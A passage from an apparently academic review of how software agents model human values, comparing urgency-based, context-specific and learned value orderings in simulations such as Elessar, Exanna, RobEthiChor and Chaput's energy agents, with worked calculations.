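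Other agents in the simulation have no values and follow norms they infer from earlier rounds. A norm-following responder averages all the demands it has seen and rejects any demand above that average. A norm-following proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. A third kind of agent learns by trial and error which demands or thresholds earn it the most money.

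Mercuur and colleagues compared their simulated players with human players, using 5,950 demands and replies from most of the studies that Cooper and Dutcher (2011) had pooled in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*. In a typical experiment, 32 anonymous players kept the same role throughout and met a new partner each round. They first compared people's behaviour in the first round with the simulated players' behaviour once it had stabilised.

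| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Share of demands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 562 | 129 | 0.81 |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 0.82 |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 0.50 |
| Money-learning agents | 551 | 259 | 0.60 |

The value agents' close match is less impressive because Mercuur and colleagues chose the weights to fit the human averages, trying about 80,000 combinations of mean and spread and keeping the closest. They had no measurements of how much real players care about wealth and fairness. Tuning didn't guarantee a match, though, since they also tuned the money-learning agents and couldn't get both the demands and the acceptance rate right at once.

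Over ten rounds, people's demands rose slightly, while their acceptance rate dipped and then recovered. The value agents couldn't reproduce these changes because, with fixed weights and no memory, they do the same thing every round. Norm agents that started from human first-round behaviour matched the human demands in almost every later round. But their acceptance rate fell to about one half right after the first round, because each responder took the first demand it saw as its threshold and about half of the next demands were higher. Populations with a minority of norm agents, such as 10 out of 32, stayed within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the human averages in most rounds, but no mixture reproduced the recovery in acceptance after round five.

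Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values are a fixed influence on behaviour and norms a changing one. They built the fixed values into the design by giving the value agents no way to learn. Each agent also follows either values or norms, so no agent combines fixed weights with changing choices. The experiment does show that a society can change its behaviour while everyone who has values keeps the same ones.

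Individual players also seem to need a memory to match the human data. Cooper and Dutcher found that a responder is less likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer was larger. Value agents without a memory can't show this pattern. The norm agents' threshold at least moves in the right direction, because a generous offer lowers the average demand they have seen and so raises the lowest offer they will accept. Cooper and Dutcher found that models of reciprocity, in which people respond to kindness with kindness and to meanness with meanness, fit the data best.

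### Importance and urgency

An agent can also keep a record of how well it has served each value. Its choice then depends on each value's importance (its fixed weight or target) and urgency (how far the agent has recently fallen short on it). A person on a diet may eat cake on their birthday without caring any less about health, because they have recently served health better than enjoyment.

The birthday cake comes from Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, in *No Pizza for You*, who designed a method for software that assists people at home. Their example is a robot that orders meals for an elderly person. Every value has a constant target and a current level, which decays over time and changes with each plan the robot carries out. The robot predicts the levels that each plan would lead to and chooses the plan with the lowest total of:

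salience of the value for this goal × (target − level)², counting only values below their target

Squaring the shortfall makes a gap of 40 count four times as much as a gap of 20. A value at or above its target has no influence.

In the example, the four values are equally salient and each has a target of 100. The levels start at 110 for the person's desires, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The table shows each meal's total at those levels and at 60, 110, 130 and 100, the levels for a person who has lately eaten cheap, healthy and dull food.

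| Meal | Effect on desire, health, wealth, sustainability | Total at 110, 50, 80, 20 | Total at 60, 110, 130, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10, +10, −7, +15 | 6,554 | 900 |
| Toast | +5, −10, −1, +20 | 7,641 | 1,225 |
| Pizza from a local shop | +20, −3, −20, +8.5 | 9,521 | 400 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20, −5, −10, −5 | 11,150 | 425 |

Under the formula Cranefield and colleagues print, the robot should order the frozen meal in the first case and the local pizza in the second, although no target or salience has changed. They report that their program chose the local pizza in the first case, so either the program used a different rule or the reported result is mistaken. The mechanism is clear enough, but the example is poor evidence that the implementation worked as described.

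### A villager who alternates between two values

Heidari and colleagues use a similar mechanism in their fishing village. They compare each value to a water tank that holds between 0 and 100 units. All tanks lose 5 units per step, and an action that serves a value refills its tank. The value's importance is the threshold below which the agent starts to feel a lack. Two formulas govern the rest:

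priority = 100 × (importance − level) / importance

refill = (100 − importance) × size of the action's effect

The agent serves the value with the highest priority. (The paper's selection formula picks the lowest, but the text makes clear that the highest is intended.) Important values refill more slowly, so the agent has to serve them more often.

Suppose a villager gives universalism an importance of 70 and power an importance of 30. At each step the villager either donates to the village council, which serves universalism, or keeps the money, which serves power. Heidari and colleagues set the effect size for both at 0.2, so donating adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 units to the universalism tank and keeping the money adds 70 × 0.2 = 14 to the power tank. Both tanks start at their thresholds and drain before each choice.

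| Step | Universalism: level (priority) | Power: level (priority) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 (7.1) | 25 (16.7) | keep |
| 2 | 60 (14.3) | 34 (−13.3) | donate |
| 3 | 61 (12.9) | 29 (3.3) | donate |
| 4 | 62 (11.4) | 24 (20.0) | keep |
| 5 | 57 (18.6) | 33 (−10.0) | donate |
| 6 | 58 (17.1) | 28 (6.7) | donate |
| 7 | 59 (15.7) | 23 (23.3) | keep |

The villager settles into donating twice for every time they keep the money. The less important value determines the first choice because a loss of 5 units is a larger share of 30 than of 70. Both tanks also slowly drain. Holding them steady would require donating in five sixths of the steps and keeping the money in five fourteenths, which together exceed the number of steps available. An agent like this can't fully satisfy both values, however it orders its choices, unless it has other ways to serve them.

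The same alternation appears in the village as a whole. In one simulation, Heidari and colleagues set the importance of universalism to 70, power to 20, and tradition and self-direction to 50 each for every villager. Working in the local factory serves tradition and working outside the village serves self-direction, and the number of villagers in each job rose and fell as they switched between the two. In a second simulation, with power at 80 and universalism at 30, more people worked outside than in the factory, although tradition and self-direction were still equally important. Fewer villagers wanted to fish, so the factory had less fish to process and fewer jobs. Heidari and colleagues had no human data to compare with either result.

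Needs that deplete over time can also change what a policy achieves. *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic* (Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people's value systems are reasonably consistent over time and between contexts. Its model translates values and motives into needs, such as safety, belonging and autonomy, which deplete until the agent acts to satisfy them. In one scenario with about 330 agents, schools closed and parents worked at home, but the peak of infections was no lower than without the closure. Agents met few others during the week, so their need for belonging grew, and at the weekend they went to the shops and mixed with people from other parts of the community.

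### A changed ordering or a memory

The villager's ranking of values by urgency changes at almost every step, and a different value comes first at steps 2 and 4. The ranking by importance stays the same. Cranefield and colleagues write that priorities between values are "not static", but they also call values a stable basis for decisions. Both descriptions are accurate if the first refers to urgency and the second to importance.

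The distinction could be empty, because a modeller can redescribe any change of ordering as a fixed rule plus a memory. For example, a convert's new priorities would follow from a constant rule that takes the conversion as an input. An urgency model is testable only if it restricts what the memory contains. In the tank model, the memory records only how well the agent has served each value, and serving a neglected value makes it less urgent again.

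With that restriction, several observations can separate the two explanations. Suppose the user of the phone assistant described earlier stops sharing their location after a month in which relatives checked on them daily. A few weeks without these checks should restore the user's willingness to share if privacy has only become urgent, but should make little difference if the user now ranks privacy above safety. A fixed ordering with a memory also predicts that the user will make the same choice on two occasions years apart if they have the same options and have recently had the same amount of privacy.

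Long-run proportions also help. The villager donates about two thirds of the time, and swapping the importance of the two values would reduce that to one third. Someone who saw only steps 3 and 4 might conclude that the ordering had reversed within a week, but a record of thirty steps would show a steady pattern. This test requires stable conditions. During a long crisis, security may stay urgent throughout, and the resulting shift in behaviour will look like a change in importance until the threat ends.

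A more direct test is to observe what people do after they have acted on a value. The tank model predicts that they will then act on it less. Bardi and Goodwin's automatic route, in which repeated activation strengthens a value, suggests the opposite in the long run. Psychologists have studied the short-run decline as moral licensing, in which people behave less well after doing something good.

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was about half a standard deviation when other people could see what participants did (g = 0.51) and absent when nobody could (g = −0.01). The tank model does not easily explain this difference, since an inner tank should fill whether or not anybody is watching. The pattern fits better with the idea that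 people relax once they have earned a good reputation. However, the comparison is between studies, and those with observers may differ from the rest in other ways.

Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found that whether a good deed leads to better or worse behaviour depends on the kind of study. A good deed reliably led to worse behaviour only in experiments that measured bad acts, such as cheating (g = 0.25). The effect was stronger in the opposite direction when people who had agreed to a small charitable request were then asked for a larger one, as they became more likely to help again (g = 0.44). After a bad deed, people did more good (g = 0.27), as the tank model would predict for a neglected value. Most of these experiments concern general moral conduct, whereas the tank model gives each value its own level. They give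 modellers, who have mostly assumed satiation so far, a reason to test it for each value.

### Promises and prohibitions

Some moral commitments lose their point if an agent can satisfy them for a while and then set them aside. A person who has kept nine promises is no freer to break the tenth, whereas someone who gave generously to charity last month can reasonably decline today. Each promise is owed to a particular person, and keeping one does nothing for the people to whom the others were made. A single tank for promise-keeping would miss this because it would add all the promises together.

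People who judge by outcomes seem to respond to their own past behaviour differently from people who judge by rules. *Rules or Consequences?*, by Cornelissen, Bashshur and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 86, 107 and 135 students recalled something ethical or unethical they had done. In the first, students then divided ten coins with a stranger. Those who judged a moral dilemma by its outcome compensated for the deed they recalled, giving 2.4 coins on average after a good one and 3.7 after a bad one. Those who judged it by a rule acted consistently with the deed, giving 3.2 after a good one and 1.8 after a bad one. The samples are small and other researchers have failed to replicate similar recall experiments, so these numbers are tentative. If the difference is real, a tank is a plausible model of people who judge by outcomes but a poor model of people who judge by rules.

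A prohibition fits even less well, because the rule of Cranefield and colleagues ignores any value whose level is above its target, so past good conduct can offset a violation. Suppose privacy has a target of 100 and a week of discretion has raised its level to 130. A plan that reveals the user's medical history and lowers the level by 25 adds nothing to the total, because 105 is still above the target.

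Giving a value the maximum importance of 100 doesn't turn it into a prohibition. Heidari and colleagues write that an agent will constantly try to satisfy such a value. Yet if all tanks start at their thresholds and each loses 5 units, that value has a priority of 5 while a value with an importance of 80 has a priority of 6.25, so the agent serves the less important value first. For a value with an importance of 100, the refill formula also gives (100 − 100) × effect size = 0, so no action can ever satisfy it.

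Whether this variation matters depends on what the model is for. In the pandemic simulation by Dignum and colleagues, agents have a need to follow the rules, but one whose autonomy has fallen too low may break the lockdown. This is sensible for predicting what people will do, since many did tire of lockdowns, but it would be a bad design for an assistant, which shouldn't disclose a secret just because it has gone a long time without serving some other value.

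A designer can handle prohibitions by removing forbidden actions before the agent compares urgencies. Heidari and colleagues instead select actions by value first and then apply norms and other filters, so if the only action that serves the most urgent value is forbidden, the agent is left with nothing to do. Promises also require a record of what the agent owes to whom, with each entry open until the agent keeps the promise or the other person releases the agent from it. A filter that rules out breaking any promise would stop an agent from missing a lunch appointment to take somebody to hospital. The designer then has to write exceptions or let a sufficiently serious need override the promise, which brings back some of the weighing that the filter was meant to prevent.

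## Agents with a separate value ordering for each context

A modeller who doubts that one value ordering fits every situation can give an agent a separate, fixed ordering for each context. The agent then looks up the ordering for its current context. Researchers have used this design in a phone assistant, a simulated society in a pandemic and robots that carry passengers. Their published tests show that such agents work, but not whether the extra orderings improve the agents' decisions.

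### An assistant that shares its user's location

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a decision method for assistants whose choices affect several people. The example is a phone app that shares its user's location with everyone, with friends, with the user's companions, or only with particular people. Sharing the user's location also reveals where the companions are, so the app takes their values into account too.

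The app considers four values: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. A context consists of the place, the people present and what they are doing. The app stores each person's ordering as a set of pairs of the form

(value j ≻ value k, context c)

where ≻ means "matters more than". Frank, a student at a mathematics Olympiad, has the pairs (pleasure ≻ privacy, Olympiad) and (recognition ≻ privacy, Olympiad). Another pair could put privacy above pleasure in a different context. Within one context the pairs must be consistent, so Frank can't rank pleasure above privacy, privacy above security and security above pleasure.

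The pairs don't record how much more one value matters than another, so users also rate the values on a fixed scale to give them weights. The app also needs groundings for the values, and these depend partly on norms. For example, Frank has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home, and his uncle Harold has forbidden him to publish Harold's location. An action's score depends on whether it keeps or breaks these norms, so a new context can change the groundings as well as the weights.

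### Choosing an option with VIKOR

To combine the values of everyone present, Ajmeri and colleagues adapted VIKOR, an existing method for comparing options on several criteria. Each value of each person is a separate criterion, so Frank and Harold together have eight. The calculation has six steps:

1. For each criterion, find the best and the worst result that any option achieves.
2. Calculate each option's loss on that criterion: weight × (best − this option's result) / (best − worst). If all options do equally well, the loss is 0.
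3. Add up the option's losses to get S, its total loss.
4. Take the largest of those losses as R, its worst single loss.
5. Rescale S and R so that the lowest among the options becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then calculate Q = k × rescaled S + (1 − k) × rescaled R, where k sets the balance between the two.
6. Choose the option with the lowest Q if it beats the next one by a threshold h, or if it is also best on both S and R. Otherwise, any option within h of the lowest Q is acceptable.

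In the worked example, Frank meets Harold in Times Square. Frank gives pleasure and recognition a weight of 2 each, and privacy and security 1 each. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4 and everything else 1. The table shows the four criteria on which the options differ, with k set to 0.5.

| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
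| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing only with Grace is the worst option for Frank's pleasure, recognition and security, so its losses are 2, 2 and 1. That makes S = 5 and R = 2. Its S is a third of the way from the lowest S (4.5) to the highest (6), and its R is the lowest, so Q = 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17. The app therefore tells only Grace. This result requires a threshold of no more than 0.33, the gap between the two lowest values of Q, because sharing with everyone has a lower total loss.

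Ajmeri and colleagues don't calculate what would happen if Harold had a different ordering, but it can be calculated from their formulas. Suppose that in another context he gives privacy a weight of 1 instead of 4, and everything else stays the same.

| Share with | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Common friends | 3 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Grace only | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The app now shares with everyone. The facts and groundings are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from Harold's value ordering. Harold's ban on publishing his location doesn't prevent this, because the app treats norms as one influence on the scores and does not enforce them.

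Frank's value ordering is the same in the two scenes that Ajmeri and colleagues describe. He ranks pleasure and recognition above privacy both at the Olympiad and in Times Square. The app has more reason to be discreet in Times Square because Harold is with Frank there.

The available options can also affect the result. With Harold's original weights, suppose the app could share only with everyone or only with Grace. One option would then be best on S and the other on R, so both would have a Q of 0.5. Removing the friends option, which had the worst score of the three, therefore turns a clear win for sharing only with Grace into a tie. An assistant can thus choose differently in different contexts because its options differ, even if nobody's weights change.

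Ajmeri and colleagues present R as the part of the method that makes it fair. They take their idea of fairness from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. But R measures the largest loss on a single value, and the person with that loss may not be the one who loses most overall. If the app tells only Grace, Frank loses a total of 5 and Harold loses nothing. If it tells everyone, Frank loses 0.5 and Harold loses 4. Telling only Grace does better on R, even though the worst-off person loses more. These comparisons also depend on how people use the rating scale, since Harold's weights add up to 7 and Frank's to 6.

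### What the simulation tested

Ajmeri and colleagues based their simulation on a survey of 58 university students, 81 per cent of them men. The students read about eight settings, including a graduation ceremony, a library, a hurricane and a drug rehabilitation centre. They imagined being in each one alone or with co-workers, family, friends or a crowd, and chose whether to share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody. They then chose again after learning which values each choice would promote or damage.

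The students chose sharing policies and did not rank values for each context. The researchers then set numbers to fit those choices. For one respondent, sharing a graduation with everyone scores 1 for pleasure, while telling nobody about a conference with co-workers scores 1 for privacy. The numbers fit either of two explanations, that this student may rank privacy higher at conferences or may think that publishing their location does more harm there.

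The simulated society had 580 agents, ten for each student. At every step each agent moved at random to another of the eight places, and its app chose a policy. Ajmeri and colleagues ran each setting three times for 2,000 steps and compared Elessar with three other strategies. One followed only the preference of the app's user, one chose the most restrictive policy that anyone present preferred, and one chose the most common preference.

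| Strategy | Average experience | Best individual experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common preference | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

The experience scores are weighted sums of how far the chosen policy served each person's values. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents' accumulated scores. Elessar helped the worst-treated person most, as expected from a method that tries to avoid large single losses. Its average was only about 2 per cent higher than the most common preference's. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, the most common preference had a slightly higher average (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still did better on fairness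 and the worst experience.

All four strategies used the same context-specific preferences and differed only in how they combined the preferences of the people present, so these gains don't measure how much context-dependent orderings help. Testing that would require also running Elessar with a single set of weights per person. Scoring both versions by the context-specific preferences would still favour the version that uses them. A better test would fit each version to some of a student's answers and compare how accurately the two predict the rest.

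The simulation also keeps each user's preferences within a context fixed over time. An agent visits the library about 250 times in 2,000 steps, and its user wants the same thing on every visit. Elessar can therefore represent somebody who is more private among co-workers than among friends, but not somebody who becomes more private over the years.

### Weights for a pandemic and for normal times

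Exanna, the framework that Tzeng and colleagues used for their mask experiment, stores weights directly. In their example, an agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and swaps these weights in normal times. Before each decision, the agent works out the context from its beliefs about the world and retrieves the matching weights.

The reported runs never give agents a separate value ordering for each context. They all take place in a pandemic and weigh health against freedom instead of privacy. The main runs use all-or-nothing weights, and additional runs give 0.7 to one value and 0.3 to the other. The place still affects what agents do, since the payoff for wearing a mask is 0.5 in a hospital and −0.5 in a park, but these payoffs don't depend on the agent's values.

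The additional runs indicate how much the size of the weights matters. In the Exanna society, a measure of how far agents departed from their own goals rose from 0.12 with the extreme weights to 0.25 with the mixed ones. Tzeng and colleagues explain that mixed weights bring the scores of the two actions closer together, so it takes less to change an agent's choice. By the same reasoning, switching between 0.6 and 0.4 would mostly affect decisions where the scores were already close.

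A table with two entries also makes priorities change abruptly. Privacy overtakes health on the day the agent's label for the world changes from "pandemic" to "normal". The Australian surveys described earlier suggest a slower return, because the shift towards conservation values was still present at the end of 2020. A modeller could add a "recovery" context between the two, but would then have to decide how long it lasts. Letting the weights drift back would be more natural, and would make the ordering vary over time.

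### Robots that negotiate over a lift

In the main example in *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), two robots are taking passengers through an airport in wheelchairs, and both need a lift that has room for only one of them. Each robot stores its passenger's ethical profile, a list of dispositions such as "give precedence to the injured", which the passenger has graded separately for each context. These dispositions are narrower than values, but the grades work like weights. The robot also has information about the passenger's current conditions, such as being injured or late for a flight.

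The robots negotiate by taking turns making offers. In each new offer, a robot reveals one more of its passenger's conditions. The other robot adds up the grades its own passenger gave to the revealed conditions, then the grades that same passenger gave to their own conditions. It gives way if the first total is higher. A robot never sees the other passenger's grades. If neither robot gives way, they use a standard rule such as first come, first served.

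Memon and colleagues invented ten people, each with one profile for an airport and another for a hospital, and had robots negotiate on behalf of all 45 pairs, four times in each context. The robots agreed in 77.8 per cent of the airport runs and 73.3 per cent of the hospital runs, taking 0.67 seconds on average. For 16 pairs, the outcome differed between the two contexts. All outcomes matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, which shows that the software follows the profiles correctly. No real person supplied a profile, so it is unknown whether real passengers would accept the decisions.

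The outcomes might differ because of the grades or the passengers' conditions, since both change between airport and hospital. The published profiles of two of the invented people, Alice and Bob, can be used to separate these influences. Alice is injured and pregnant, and Bob is elderly and in poor health. Bob is also late for his flight at the airport, and injured and distressed at the hospital. The table shows the totals Bob's robot would reach if each condition counted under the disposition it most obviously fits. Memon and colleagues did not run the combinations in the last two rows.

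| Conditions | Grades | Total for Alice | Total for Bob | Does Bob's robot give way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | 9 | 14 | No |
| Hospital | Hospital | 14 | 13 | Yes |
| Hospital | Airport | 9 | 12 | No |
| Airport | Hospital | 11 | 7 | Yes |

Alice's robot refuses to give way in all four cases. Bob's robot gives way whenever it uses his hospital grades, whichever set of conditions applies, so the grades decide the outcome for this pair. Bob grades precedence for the elderly at 4 in the airport and 1 in the hospital, and precedence for the injured at 1 in the airport and 3 in the hospital. His context-dependent ordering therefore changes a decision, although the researchers wrote the grades themselves. Repeating the calculation for all 16 pairs would show how typical Alice and Bob are.

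Some of the same researchers extend the argument to software that monitors its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour while running. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* gives the example of an environmental monitoring drone. Flying more often gives better data but disturbs wildlife and intrudes on nearby residents. How much disturbance is acceptable may depend on the season, the location and the mood of the community. A designer could write a table for the seasons and locations, but not for every community event or change of opinion. For such cases, the paper proposes letting systems update ethical preferences as they run, but it offers research questions and no working method.

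Some rules for both the robots and the proposed drone are kept outside the table, so a change of context can't weaken them. This follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, which covers requirements such as law and safety, and soft ethics, which covers the remaining choices. For the drone, aviation rules hold in every season, and only the balance between data, privacy and wildlife can vary.

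### Is it one fixed ordering after all?

A modeller could also describe all these agents as having a single fixed ordering. Exanna, for example, has two sets of weights for privacy and health. A modeller could split privacy into two values, "privacy in a pandemic" and "privacy in normal times", do the same for health, and let an action promote each value only in its own context. Four fixed weights (0.6 and 0.4 for the pandemic values, 0.4 and 0.6 for the normal ones) would then give every action the same score as before. The same method can turn any table of orderings into one fixed list.

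Dietrich and List (2016) make this equivalence explicit in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. In their theory of choice, a person sees each option as a bundle of properties, notices only some of them in a given context, and picks the bundle that ranks highest in an ordering that never changes. They point out that one can describe the same choices either as the person's preferences changing while the options stay the same, or as the preferences staying the same while the person sees the options differently.

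They still argue against building the richer descriptions into the options from the start. A modeller doesn't know which properties a person will notice, and can at best infer them from the person's choices. The person may also notice different properties of the same option on different occasions. And if the modeller treats a slice of cake as a different object whenever the slices around it change, the model no longer records that it is the same slice.

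For an assistant, it matters why a person's choices vary. Dietrich and List describe guests choosing from a fruit basket. Pauline prefers large fruit but politely avoids taking the last one of its kind, so she takes one of two small apples and leaves the only banana, which is bigger. William does the same until somebody adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket. The smell makes him forget about politeness, and he takes the banana. Pauline cares about size and politeness in every context, though the polite choice depends on what is in the basket, while William cares about politeness only in some contexts.

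A table that stored a separate ordering for each kind of basket would reproduce both guests' choices. But an assistant that used the table to choose for William would choose greedily whenever there was chocolate, and he might prefer that it didn't. Dietrich and List suggest that variation like William's often reflects limited rationality. *The view from manywhere* (2023) describes the same difficulty in economics, where researchers must decide whether to treat context-dependent preferences as evidence of what is good for a person or ignore them. The designer of an assistant faces this decision for every entry in the table, because the assistant will act on whatever ordering is stored for a context.

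Redescribing contexts can make a model impossible to refute, as unrestricted memory can in an urgency model. If the phone assistant's user shares their location on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, a modeller can always find some difference between the days and call it a new context. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine a similar move by philosophers who defend rules of rational choice against counterexamples by redescribing the outcomes. This often saves a rule only because the rule no longer applies to the choices in the counterexample. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without constraints "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

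Philosophers disagree about which constraints to impose. John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that somebody might irrationally prefer one anyway. His objection is strong if the aim is to predict behaviour, because a simulation of William has to include the effect of the chocolate. Broome's rule is more useful for an assistant designed to leave out variation that the user has no good reason for.

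Dietrich and List impose a constraint that suits both purposes. If two contexts share all the context properties in the model, the same considerations must count in both. A modeller who claims that the user's priorities differed on Monday and Tuesday must therefore name a property that differed, such as who the user was with. That makes the claim testable, because the user should have the same priorities whenever they are with the same people.

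The test works because contexts recur. A modeller could turn a time-varying ordering into a fixed one by defining "privacy in 2026" and "privacy in 2036" as separate values, but 2026 will never recur, so nobody could check whether the old priorities would return with it. The model would be testable only if it included a rule for how the weights change from year to year, which a list of dated values doesn't provide.

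### The number of weights

Giving each context its own value ordering requires many more weights than using a single ordering. With four values, one ordering takes three free weights. The survey for Elessar covers eight places and five kinds of company, so separate orderings would take 120 free weights per person across the 40 contexts. Distinguishing day from night would double that to 240. Tzeng and colleagues warn of a related problem with Exanna, whose agents learn rules for combinations of features and could face an unmanageable number of them.

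Each choice of a sharing policy only narrows the range of possible weights for its own context. Estimating all the weights from users' choices would therefore require several choices in every context, but few people experience enough hurricanes to make several choices in that context.

A modeller can reduce the number by assuming that contexts have something in common. For example, each person can have a basic set of weights, an adjustment for each place and an adjustment for each kind of company. This takes 3 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 36 numbers, since one place and one kind of company serve as the starting point and need no adjustment. This method assumes that being with friends shifts a person's priorities by the same amount in a library as in a bar. The modeller can also use the shared activation discussed earlier, in which a context strengthens or weakens each value equally for everyone.

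| Model | Numbers per person | Numbers for 580 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering everywhere | 3 | 1,740 |
| Separate adjustments for place and company | 36 | 20,880 |
| Separate weights for each of 40 contexts | 120 | 69,600 |
| Shared activation | 3, plus 120 that everyone shares | 1,860 |

Shared activation needs little more data than a single ordering, but it can't represent a context that affects two people in opposite ways. If being with others makes one student value privacy more and another value it less, the model will estimate an average effect that fits neither. The separate adjustments can represent such differences, so they are a reasonable compromise when a modeller has a few dozen answers from each person.

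A full table also gives no guidance for a context it doesn't contain. An app with an entry for an airport but none for a ferry terminal has to guess or ask. Dietrich and List's approach helps because a model based on properties can combine them in new ways. Ajmeri and colleagues already describe some of their places by whether they are safe and others by whether they are sensitive. If the app tied its weights to those properties, it could treat the ferry terminal like any other safe place, though the accuracy of that prediction would depend on how well the properties were chosen.

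### Who decides what counts as context

In all of these systems, the designers decided which contexts there would be. Ajmeri and colleagues chose the eight places and the five kinds of company. Memon and colleagues wrote the list of dispositions for the airport and the hospital. Their invented passengers can grade "give precedence to the elderly" differently in the two places, but can't add a third context with different priorities.

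If a model's description of context leaves out a relevant feature, a modeller can mistake variation between contexts for change over time. Suppose the user of a location-sharing app shares their location freely among friends, except when a former partner is in the group. The app records the context only as "with friends". If the former partner starts to come along more often, the user will refuse more often, and it will look as if they have come to care more about privacy in general. An app that updated its weights in response would then withhold the user's location too often from all their friends.

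Adding every feature that might matter adds weights and makes the model harder to refute. Dietrich and List compare the choice of properties to a statistician's choice of explanatory variables, which should be generous but not unreasonably so. They note that a model with more properties can explain more patterns of choice. A modeller could therefore require each new feature to improve the model's predictions of choices not used to fit it.

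The way a system describes a context also limits which situations it can distinguish. RobEthiChor stores a context as a list of labels and values, such as "location: airport". Memon and colleagues acknowledge that such lists can't represent hierarchies or complex relationships well. For example, a passenger at a clinic inside an airport is in both a medical setting and an airport, and Bob's grades for those two contexts conflict. The designer would have to create a separate context for airport clinics or decide which label takes precedence.

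Even with a good list of contexts, somebody has to determine which one applies, and Ajmeri and colleagues do not cover how to sense context. People can disagree over the label because it determines which value ordering an agent uses. If a health agency could switch every Exanna agent from "normal" to "pandemic", it would put health above privacy for all users with the example weights, without asking any of them to reconsider their values. Individuals could also exploit labels. For example, a passenger who falsely told the robot that they were injured would gain priority unless somebody checked.

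*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* lists as an open question how software can update ethical preferences from contextual signals without enabling manipulation. Designers could at least show users which context the system has detected and let them correct it. This would not be enough for the robots, because a passenger who corrects the context may be claiming the lift at someone else's expense.

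## Learning value orderings from users' answers and choices

A table of value orderings for each context works only if somebody can fill it in. An agent can instead learn the entries by asking its user what to do when values conflict, or by inferring them from the user's choices. Both methods need a lot of data, and the user's priorities may change while the agent is still collecting it.

### An energy agent that asks its user

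Chaput's thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* describes agents that decide how much electricity a household, office or school takes from a simulated grid. The agents learn by trying actions and receiving a score, or reward, for the results. Other programs score each action on four values, including environmental sustainability, affordability and well-being.

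Many learning methods combine such scores into one number, which can hide a conflict between values. Suppose three actions score [0.5, 0.5], [1, 0] and [0, 1] on two values. Each averages 0.5, so an agent that stores only the average might pick one at random. The first action treats both values equally, while each of the others sacrifices one value completely. A weighted sum could distinguish the actions (weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give totals of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4), but the agent would first have to know the user's weights. Chaput's agents therefore keep a separate estimate for each value.

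Before an agent serves a user, it looks for good actions in a learning phase guided by five "exploration profiles". One profile weights the four values equally, at 0.25 each. Each of the other four gives one value a weight of 0.9 and the other three about 0.033 each. For each profile, the agent tries variations on known actions and keeps those that do better under that profile's weights. The weights are used only in this search, because if they also determined what the agent did for its user, the designer would settle the conflicts that Chaput wants to leave to the user.

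During this phase the agent always tries the action it has tried least often in its current situation. Otherwise luck could create a false dilemma. An action tried once might seem to score [1, 0.3] when its true scores are [0.75, 0.3]. The agent would then ask the user to choose between it and a well-tested action with [0.8, 0.7], which is in fact better on both values.

Once the agent is in use, it tests for a dilemma in three steps:

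1. It discards every action that some other action matches on all values and beats on at least one.
2. For each remaining action and each value, it divides the estimated score by the score of an imaginary action that always earned the maximum reward. This makes estimates comparable however long the agent has trained. An estimate of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 and mediocre if it is 11.
3. It compares these ratios with thresholds that the user has set, such as 80 per cent for one value and 75 per cent for another. If no action reaches all the thresholds, the situation is a dilemma.

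If at least one action is acceptable, the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest sum of scores without asking the user. The thresholds therefore determine how much the user gets to decide. For example, if the scores of the three actions above are treated as ratios and both thresholds are 0.4, the agent takes the action scored [0.5, 0.5] without asking, even if the user would have preferred the one scored [1, 0]. It does ask if both thresholds are 0.6.

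Chaput first tried a simpler test that counted a situation as a dilemma whenever more than one action remained after the first step, but every situation met this condition. For example, an action that scores 0.900001 on one value and 0 on the other three remains alongside one that scores 0.9 on all four, though hardly anyone would hesitate between them.

### Contexts that the user defines

In a dilemma, the agent shows its user the available actions and their expected effects. The user picks one and then moves sliders to set a lower and an upper limit for each feature of the situation, such as the hour or the level of comfort. These limits define a context, which the agent stores with the chosen action. In later dilemmas, the agent repeats a stored action if every feature lies within the limits of its context, and otherwise asks the user again. If a user chooses low consumption at 2:00 and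 sets the limits at midnight and 5:00, the agent won't ask again at 2:01 but may at 7:00.

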